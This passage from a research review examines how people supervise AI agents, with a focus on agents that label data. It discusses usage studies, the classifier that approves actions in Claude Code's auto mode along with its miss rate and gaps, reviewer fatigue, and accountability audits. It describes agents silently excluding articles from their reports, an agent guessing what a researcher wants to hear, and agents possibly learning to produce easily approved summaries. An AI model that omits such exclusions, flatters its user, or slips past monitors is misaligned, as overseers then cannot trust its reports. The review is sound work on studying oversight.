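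Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Under this definition, even a system that follows a fixed labelling prompt would count as an agent if it saved its labels with a tool.

The study draws on two sources:

- Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish, but which overwhelmingly involve software.
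- Tool calls on Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. The sample of 998,481 calls covers many more kinds of work, but the researchers saw each call in isolation and could not piece together whole runs.

A turn in Claude Code runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users set smaller tasks. Turn length is only a rough guide to supervision, because a faster model shortens turns even if people behave as before.

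The other main measures compare new users with experienced ones, and simple tasks with complex ones:

| Measure | New users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
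| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how users supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users can supervise well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. The API figures are consistent with this interpretation, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

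The figures could also mean that experienced users check less. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be corrections that a new user would have made by refusing. Many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

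The experienced users were also heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared the autonomy they grant agents in 11 kinds of work with their approval habits for seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of 110 comparisons linked autonomy to the use of safeguards, though such a link might be expected if automatic approval were part of a better style of supervision.

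This weakens the more favourable reading but does not refute it, because those comparisons left out how closely developers watch an agent at work. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed, while only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

Counting interruptions also leaves out most of the corrections people make. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 3.5–5% of turns. But after roughly 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished.

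Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in the SWE-chat data, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Developers who publish their sessions may be unusual, so neither result is a safe guide to what an agent would do in an annotation project.

Users can push back only if they notice that something is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it. People cannot test stance labels in this way.

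### Claude's labels in the usage studies

Anthropic's study is an example of delegated annotation. Claude read each sampled API call with its surrounding conversation and judged how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. People wrote the instructions, so Claude worked mainly as an LLM annotator, but they left some definitions to it. The researchers asked it to score risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 without defining each level, and it grouped the reasons for interruptions into categories, some of which people then merged or renamed.

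Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they validated Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Labels indicating that no person was involved were nearly always right. But Claude sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that somebody had written earlier. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, including its overall estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop.

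The drop in human involvement, from 87% of calls on simple tasks to 67% on complex ones, is probably real, though both percentages may be too high. Suppose Claude never misses a real person but wrongly reports one in 20% of unsupervised calls. The true share of unsupervised calls is then 13% / 0.8 ≈ 16% for simple tasks and 33% / 0.8 ≈ 41% for complex ones, so the true gap is 25 points instead of 20. Uneven errors could create a false gap, as they did between two newspapers, but to produce the whole gap here, Claude would have to be wrong about roughly 60% of the unsupervised simple calls and none of the complex ones.

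Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked more directly at who decides what. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude:

| Kind of decision | Examples | Made by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to do, which approach to take, what counts as done | About 70% |
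| Execution | Which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run | About 20% |

Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting about once every 110 actions.

The researchers checked the model's labels for the type of work against automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. But logs can't show who made a decision, so the 70% and 20% figures have weaker support. The labels also agreed with those of a strong reference model in most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic notes that these sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. SWE-chat did compare its LLM labels with expert ones, and warned that LLMs are not reliable annotators. Its lead author, Joachim Baumann, also led the study of LLM hacking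 described earlier.

In annotation, a researcher could make most of the planning decisions and still leave the meaning of the labels to the agent. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to count hostile words in the 2,000 articles, and the agent writes the list of words into a script. The researcher chose the approach, but because the list is part of the code, the model might class it as an execution decision, even though the list defines what counts as "hostile".

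Such cases are probably becoming more common, since writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the seven months. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with Claude as it works. These runs make up a substantial share of activity and are probably the least supervised.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports from OpenAI's records that the number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. These figures do not measure how closely users check the agents' work, but a person running three agents has less attention for each.

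### How much supervision was needed?

Anthropic argues that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures don't show whether supervision became less necessary, because nobody tested what would have happened without the remaining interventions. The success rate also relies on Claude's own judgment of which tasks succeeded.

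Anthropic's other evidence is a comparison with tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time Claude ran. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and users have good reason to keep checking an agent that fails half the time.

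### When software approves the actions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Its newer "auto mode" passes most of this work to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles each action:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead.
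3. A classifier, which is another Claude model, examines everything else, including commands and web requests. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and looks again, more carefully, at anything it flags.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decisions. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

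In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by how people were using the old prompts:

- Users approved 97% of permission requests.
- They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely.
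- 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about commands.

An approval rate of 97% does not show whether people were paying attention. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests should be refused. A careful user refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad requests. Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex, and cites an experiment in which testers missed most dangerous commands.

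Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention, though respondents may overstate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

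Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Like other permission checks, auto mode does not evaluate annotation decisions. If an agent merges "neutral" with "against" in a codebook inside the project folder, auto mode approves the edit at step 2, without sending it to the classifier. A script that labels data by keyword would reach the classifier, but only to be checked for harm such as deleted files and leaked data.

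The figure for rejected plans is more encouraging. People may reject a plan to add a detail rather than to correct a mistake, but they evidently don't approve every plan automatically. A plan that lists the agent's categories, codebook and exclusions could therefore serve as the checkpoint before labelling. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes some developers who already start supervising while they configure the agent and plan the work.

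### Agents that companies build for a particular job

Companies that build their own agents appear to supervise them more closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results concern 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. People checked the outputs of 74% of the systems.

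The 68% is based on 60 systems and the 74% on 31, so fewer practitioners answered these questions than the headline number suggests. Even with a random sample, the true values could lie between about 56% and 79%, and between 57% and 86%, respectively. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events, so the sample was not random. Pan and colleagues also call human evaluation the primary method, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% used an LLM as a judge. The survey therefore shows that human checking was common, but it doesn't measure how much each team relied on it.

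The low step counts partly reflect how the systems were built. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so many of these "agents" are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows. One system runs a fixed series of medical insurance checks, starting with the patient's coverage.

That team and one other used a review routine that would suit annotation well. An LLM scored its confidence in each response, experts examined the low-confidence responses, and each team checked a random sample of the rest. A labelling project that used this routine and recorded each item's chance of selection could also correct its estimates with the methods of Egami and colleagues.

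### Social scientists who use coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026. Although 81% had used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists. Nearly all the agent users (97%) had AI write code for analysing data.

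These figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted people interested in AI. But the survey counted only command-line agents, so it missed researchers who used only desktop apps. The figures date from early 2026, and use of coding agents has grown rapidly since.

Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. So in many projects, the person directing the agent may be the least experienced member of the team. The survey covers who uses agents and for which tasks, but not how closely users check the agents.

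In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Pepinsky gives his impression of Claude Code. He found that it wrote and ran analyses faster and better than he could, but when it interpreted the results, it made mistakes and seemed to guess what he wanted to hear. He worries that a researcher who hands over the analysis might not know what the agent did or chose not to do. He advises using agents for tasks that involve following rules, and not for interpretation.

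Applying a finished codebook is mostly rule-following, but some labelling decisions require interpretation, such as whether an article that quotes only critics is hostile.

### The missing figures on annotation

No published figures appear to exist on how closely people supervise agents that label data. The nearest evidence concerns LLM annotators. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept. These papers included 50 separate measurement tasks, 47 of which involved labelling or coding data.

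| What the papers reported | Tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No definition of the concept beyond a word or short phrase | 29 |
| Comparison with human labels or survey answers | 30 |
| No validation of any kind | 8 |

In one paper, researchers asked a model whether posts were "offensive" without defining the word. In another case, only 50 of 68,000 posts had human labels to check against. Some researchers may have done checks they did not report, but readers can't rely on those.

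In these projects, researchers had chosen the concept and the model, and the papers had passed review at leading journals, but more than half of the tasks left the concept undefined and about one in six had no reported validation. Supervision of agents could be better than this if researchers check a method more carefully when they know an agent chose it, or worse if they don't know which choices need checking. To find out, someone would have to record whether people read the agent's codebook before labelling began, what they changed in it and how many labels they compared with their own.

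## Research on human review: how much checking is needed and whether it works

A researcher who gets 2,000 labelled articles back from an agent has to decide how many to check. This number is easy to calculate if the researcher picks articles at random and judges each one correctly. However, experiments with people who review AI-made labels cast doubt on whether reviewers judge them correctly.

### How many labels to check

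If the researcher checks 100 random labels and finds no errors, the error rate across all the labels could still be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, when a check of n random labels finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30 or so.

| Labels checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong labels among 2,000 |
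|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About 280 |
| 100 | 3% | About 60 |
| 300 | 1% | About 20 |

A check of stance labels will nearly always find some errors, so the researcher usually needs to estimate how accurate the labels are. If accuracy is around 90%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385 labels

That figure applies to a very large archive. For a collection of 2,000 articles, a standard adjustment lowers it to 323. Greater precision requires much more checking. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, recommends a margin of error of 1 percentage point and gives 96% as an example of expected accuracy. With those values, the researcher would have to check 850 of the 2,000 articles.

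Setting the sample size as a percentage of the dataset can mislead, because precision depends mostly on the number of labels checked. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used human labels for 1,000 election-related posts, about 1% of its dataset, and cites simulations in which 1% was enough to validate a classifier. That is a large sample, but 1% of a 2,000-article dataset would be only 20 articles.

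Fewer labels may be enough to decide whether an LLM can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) typically needed 100 to 150 human-labelled items at its stricter setting. In three datasets, the LLM failed the test however many items people had labelled.

### Which labels to check

A single sample drawn from both newspapers measures the accuracy of the whole collection, but it can hide uneven errors like those in the earlier example. To estimate the accuracy for each newspaper to within about 3 points, the researcher needs a separate sample of about 278 articles from each, or 556 in total. Estimates of the error rate for a single label are less precise because they use fewer articles. If 30% of a newspaper's articles are hostile, its sample will include about 83 of them, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 7 points.

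Reviewers can fix errors efficiently by concentrating on the labels the model is unsure about. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion piece, predicts that human annotators will become auditors who may concentrate on low-confidence labels and higher-risk topics. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), describes a study of satellite images in which using the LLM's own stated uncertainty reduced the need for experts.

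This approach misses errors in labels the model is confident about. Suppose the model is unsure about 400 of the 2,000 labels, and gets 30% of those and 5% of the other 1,600 wrong. Someone who corrects all the uncertain labels removes 120 errors and leaves 80. If those 80 are all articles from one newspaper that the model wrongly labelled hostile because they quote a critic, they raise that newspaper's apparent rate by eight points. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) also warns that an LLM's estimate of its own confidence can be unreliable. The researcher should therefore check a random sample of the confident labels too.

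A deliberately unbalanced sample also can't measure overall accuracy without a correction. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which covers psychological risks in LLM conversations, reports 92.4% agreement between LLM and human labels. Its sample overrepresented rare cases, so the figure does not describe the accuracy of all the labels, as the paper cautions.

### Do people notice wrong labels?

Beck's dissertation also reports an experiment on how well people check labels that appear to come from an AI, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe more fully in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States and showed each worker ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers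 had prepared these statements themselves, with errors modelled on ones that LLMs had made.

The researchers randomly varied three things: whether a worker who rejected a value had to enter the correct one, whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would get a bonus of £0.75. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong values. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

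| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| Having to enter the right value | Fewer rejections; accuracy of 68%, against 66% without the requirement |
| First three values all right or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Bonus for the most accurate workers | No clear effect |
| Favourable attitude to AI (not randomised) | Odds of accepting a wrong value about 38% higher |

These are low scores, since a worker who rejected every value would have been right 57% of the time.

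The extra effort of entering a correction made people less willing to reject a value. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values, so overall accuracy did not fall. A researcher whose main aim is to find errors should still avoid requiring corrections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

Sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, although they also rejected more correct ones. Near the average score, they were only about three percentage points more accurate than people with more favourable attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. Choosing sceptical reviewers might help a little, but the experiment doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work.

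The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules. Most errors in stance labels are of this last kind. If a reviewer who catches only 31% of errors finds none in 100 labels, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, rather than 3%. Trained coders might do considerably better than the experiment's online workers, who had to learn the rules from a short tutorial.

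### Seeing the AI's label first

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much the suggestions swayed people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made that comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 online annotators. In the main part of their study, people applied 20 labels to 200 quotes from conversations about health and COVID-19 vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some people saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats.

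| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes that gave "basing decisions on data" as a motivation | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score and the number of quotes are for suggestions shown as plain text. The extra time may have come from an added question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that suggestions saved time.

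GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 although its labels had not changed, because people had moved their own labels towards its answers. The reference labels were therefore no longer independent of GPT-4. Some suggestions may have improved people's labels, since unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, but the study had no expert answers to check this against. Suggestions can also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with an LLM was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

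A small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) suggests otherwise. Two annotators labelled emotions in short texts, and their agreement with the LLM fell only slightly when the researchers hid its labels, though labelling took about 50% longer without them. The first phase used only 40 texts, so the larger experiments deserve much more weight.

People who check an agent's labels should label each article before they see the agent's answer, but their own errors will then look like the agent's. If a person and an agent are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no label, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on only 82% of articles (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A second person should settle the disagreements without knowing which label came from the agent.

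### The argument that supervision wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities needed to supervise them. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It starts from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when the system fails.

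Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents, which are too flexible for developers to test every sequence of actions in advance. Someone therefore has to supervise the work as it happens, facing more information than they can read and a stream of requests for permission. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, makes the problem worse. Over time, people who rarely do the task themselves also lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on approvals from tired people, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

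The evidence for these claims varies in how directly it concerns agents:

| Claim | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop paying attention to requests | Usage records and developer surveys, described earlier | Boredom among people supervising several drones |
| People accept wrong output | Developers who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan, or that code was correct because it passed tests | Experiments on AI advice and suggested labels |
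| People lose skills | Developers' reports of feeling distant from the code | Studies of colonoscopy, essay writing with ChatGPT and earlier automation |
| Careless approvals make agents worse | None; Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop | Users' preference for chatbots that flatter them |

The first two claims are reasonably well supported. The claim about loss of skill is mostly inferred from other kinds of work. The essay study, for example, measured brain activity, not the ability to supervise.

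*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on human review of agents' work. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

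Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval is the most likely explanation, but concede that the agents may have improved. They argue that the drop in comments points to reflexive approval, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code also needs fewer comments, and reviewers probably comment less when they approve code than when they request changes. The study also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Each reviewer gains experience over time, though, and half of them had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more errors. Planting known errors in the code would have tested that.

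### Proposed remedies

Planted errors are among the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Several of the others would also suit annotation:

- Have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's.
- Define what the agent may do alone, so that approvals are rare, and let people review a finished batch of work instead of single actions.
- Use software to check anything that does not require judgement.
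- Schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the task without AI.
- Choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output, and remove targets that reward speed.

They also suggest tracking whether reviewers become faster or disagree less often, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies. The experiments on suggested labels support the first remedy, although Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that make them think first. Support for rewards is weaker. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no clear effect, but the bonus was small. Telling people about the risks may not help much either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security incidents or similar concerns approved actions without close review more often than other developers. However, those developers may have used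 agents more and so met more problems.

Planted errors would also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose the researcher plants 20 wrong labels in a batch of 300, and the reviewer catches 14, or 70%. If the reviewer also finds 21 real errors, the batch probably contains about 21 / 0.7 = 30 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If Beck and colleagues had planted typing errors, their workers would have looked far more reliable at applying the rules than they were.

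### The case for checking less

More review can make labels worse, because reviewers sometimes change correct labels. Suppose an LLM labels 95% of the 2,000 articles correctly, so 100 labels are wrong. A person then reviews all of them, corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct labels. The review fixes 60 labels and spoils 95, so errors rise from 100 to 135. With that correction rate, review reduces errors only if the person wrongly changes fewer than about 3% of the correct labels. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers accepted the correct value in one table only 21% of the time, because seeing that it was correct took specialist knowledge.

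The example assumes a very accurate LLM, but Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models often match human annotators. Checking every label also takes time that the researcher could spend on the codebook. At three minutes an article, checking 2,000 articles takes 100 hours, while checking two samples of 278 takes about 28 hours.

Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, so they don't defend approving every step either. But they reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works.

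That reply is less convincing for annotation because a researcher can check the labels the next day, before anyone uses them, and can cheaply run the labelling again. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. A labelling project can meet all three conditions if the agent works on a copy of the data and saves every version of its codebook and labels.

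### Where to put the checks

No study appears to have compared different places to put human checks in an agent-run labelling project, so the division below is inferred from evidence on codebooks, labelling errors and reviewers.

| Annotation decision | Suggested check | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of text and categories | Approval beforehand | Read sample articles and see whether the categories fit them |
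| Codebook | Approval beforehand | Apply it to a few dozen articles, including borderline ones |
| Labelling method, model and prompt | Approval beforehand | Compare results with held-out reference labels |
| Rules for exclusions and disagreements | Approval beforehand | Ask which articles each rule would affect |
| Individual labels | Sampling afterwards | Label a random sample from each newspaper without seeing the agent's labels |
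| Excluded articles | Sampling afterwards | Read a random sample of them |
| File handling and calculations | Automated tests | Count articles, check for invalid labels and rerun the code |
| Final report | Automated tests, then a person | Match the numbers to saved output, then compare the text with the provenance record |

Few decisions need approval beforehand, and each can affect hundreds of labels. Checking a sample of labels afterwards is a poor way to catch a bad codebook, because a reviewer who follows the same codebook will agree with the agent. Individual labels are too numerous to approve one by one, but a random sample can measure their error rate.

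Automated tests suit rules that leave no room for interpretation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) used an LLM to answer codebook questions about published papers. Software checked that each answer had the right type and retried failed extractions up to twice. The researchers also compared the LLM's answers with human labels for 125 papers, and reported only the questions on which it was more than 75% accurate. Simple counts would have caught the missing articles in Lee and colleagues' runs and the unreadable sessions in Chen and colleagues' project.

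Requiring a reviewer to approve rules beforehand can also fail. In Chen and colleagues' project, the reviewer accepted the plausible rule about "prove this". A reviewer should therefore ask for more than the agent's reasons. The agent can list the articles whose labels a new rule would change, and the reviewer can label some of them before seeing the proposed labels.

An approval also covers only the version of the codebook that the person read, so it offers little protection if the agent can edit the codebook halfway through the labelling. The harness can prevent this by making the approved codebook read-only. Any change would then need a new approval, and every article it could affect would need to be relabelled.

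## Audits of public documents: who can answer for an agent's labels

Reviewers and automated tests will miss some errors, and the person who notices one may be someone outside the project. Suppose the agent's script skips every article above a certain length, and its report does not mention this. The first newspaper has no articles that long, but the second has 200, mostly detailed analysis, and only 20 of them are hostile to immigration.

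| | First newspaper | Second newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile articles, full collection | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Hostile articles, those the agent labelled | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |

Every label is correct, but the researcher publishes a five-point gap with a p-value of about 0.02. The second newspaper objects.

The effect of an objection to a published label depends on whether anyone is accountable for that label. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses a definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, under which an actor is accountable if it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it, and require a correction or some other consequence. For published labels, the forum might be a journal editor, a university's research integrity office or a court. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but an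 editor cannot usefully sanction it, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the labels.

A log is useful evidence in that process but cannot replace it. The agent's log may well record that it skipped 200 files, but that entry doesn't show whether anyone had allowed the agent to exclude articles, or whether anyone read the entry before publication. The newspaper probably can't see the log, and even with a copy it would still need someone with the power to correct the paper.

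### What 63 public documents explain

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much an outsider can learn about these matters from public documents on agents. They chose 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, all released since 2020. One coder judged how clearly each document described a set of features.

| Feature | What it means | Clear | Partial |
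|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | The tools, files and systems the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring traces | A history of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint placement | A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent validation | A checker that is separate from the agent | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| Contestability | A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

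Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the public record is much clearer about what agents do than about who can stop them, check them or put things right. They worry that companies will present ever more detailed logs as accountability, leaving users to find and prove errors after it is too late to prevent them.

The imbalance is probably real, but the first column exaggerates it. A document entered the sample only if it described a system that could act and at least one mechanism through which it acted, which favours tool mediation. The coding rules favoured it too, since naming the agent's tools was enough for a "clear" on tool mediation, while promising human review without saying when it happened earned only a "partial" on checkpoints. The difference is much smaller if clear and partial descriptions both count, with tool mediation in 55 documents and checkpoints in 46. Contestability still comes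 last, with 29.

Complaints also had little relevance to many of the research papers. A paper that introduces a test of web browsing has to describe the browser, but it doesn't have to explain what happens to a customer whose booking the agent cancels. But the 17 other documents showed the same pattern: 11 were clear about tools, one about checkpoints and one about contestability.

Shi and DiFranzo do not treat their count of one in 63 as an estimate of how many agents let people contest their actions, because they picked documents rich in technical detail. A company may handle complaints through its terms of service or a support desk that its technical papers never mention. A single annotator assigned the audit's labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Disagreement is most likely on the many "partial" labels.

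### What companies publish about their products

Staufer and colleagues looked at products instead of documents. Their index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact for each of 30 agents, and they found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields (56%). The missing share was highest for agents that businesses configure themselves (66%) and lowest for chat-based agents (44%). For 23 of the 30 agents, they found nothing about testing by outsiders.

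A system card is a developer's report on a system's tests and risks. Only four agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies typically rely on documents about the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and permissions that turn a model into an agent.

An empty field means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public by the end of 2025, so a company may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

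Claude Code and Codex, the agents in most of the experiments on data analysis, are therefore among the best documented. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. But those fields cover matters such as guardrails, isolation from the rest of the computer and outside testing, so a researcher could read all of it without learning whether the agent tends to drop long articles. The index's findings on monitoring are more relevant to labelling. Ten of the 30 agents give users a detailed trace of their actions and six give only a summary, so a researcher might struggle to reconstruct a run with many of the products.

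### Following the newspaper's objection

Shi and DiFranzo suggest following one consequential action through seven stages, from permission to contestation. They argue that a list of features can mislead, because a product may have logs, human review and error handling that do not connect. A reviewer might approve deletions but not exclusions, for instance. Applied to the 200 missing articles, the stages look like this:

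| Stage | Question | Record needed | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who allowed the agent to exclude articles? | Written instructions with a rule on exclusions | Researcher, before the run |
| Action | Which step removed them? | The script and a list of the 200 articles | Researcher, by setting up the software to save both |
| Trace | How did the exclusions lead to the published 35%? | A log linking the request, script, labels and final figure | Company that supplies the agent, by producing the log; researcher, by keeping it |
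| Checkpoint | Who could have stopped it in time? | A dated approval of the exclusion rule | Researcher or a colleague, before labelling |
| Validation | Did anything other than the agent check the result? | A count of articles received and labelled, by newspaper | Researcher, with a test the agent cannot edit |
| Recovery | What can still be put right? | Saved data, codebook and code | Researcher, by labelling the 200 and redoing the comparison; journal, by publishing a correction |
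| Contestation | How can the newspaper get a review? | A contact, a version number for the analysis and the labels for its own articles | Newspaper, by objecting; editor or university, by deciding |

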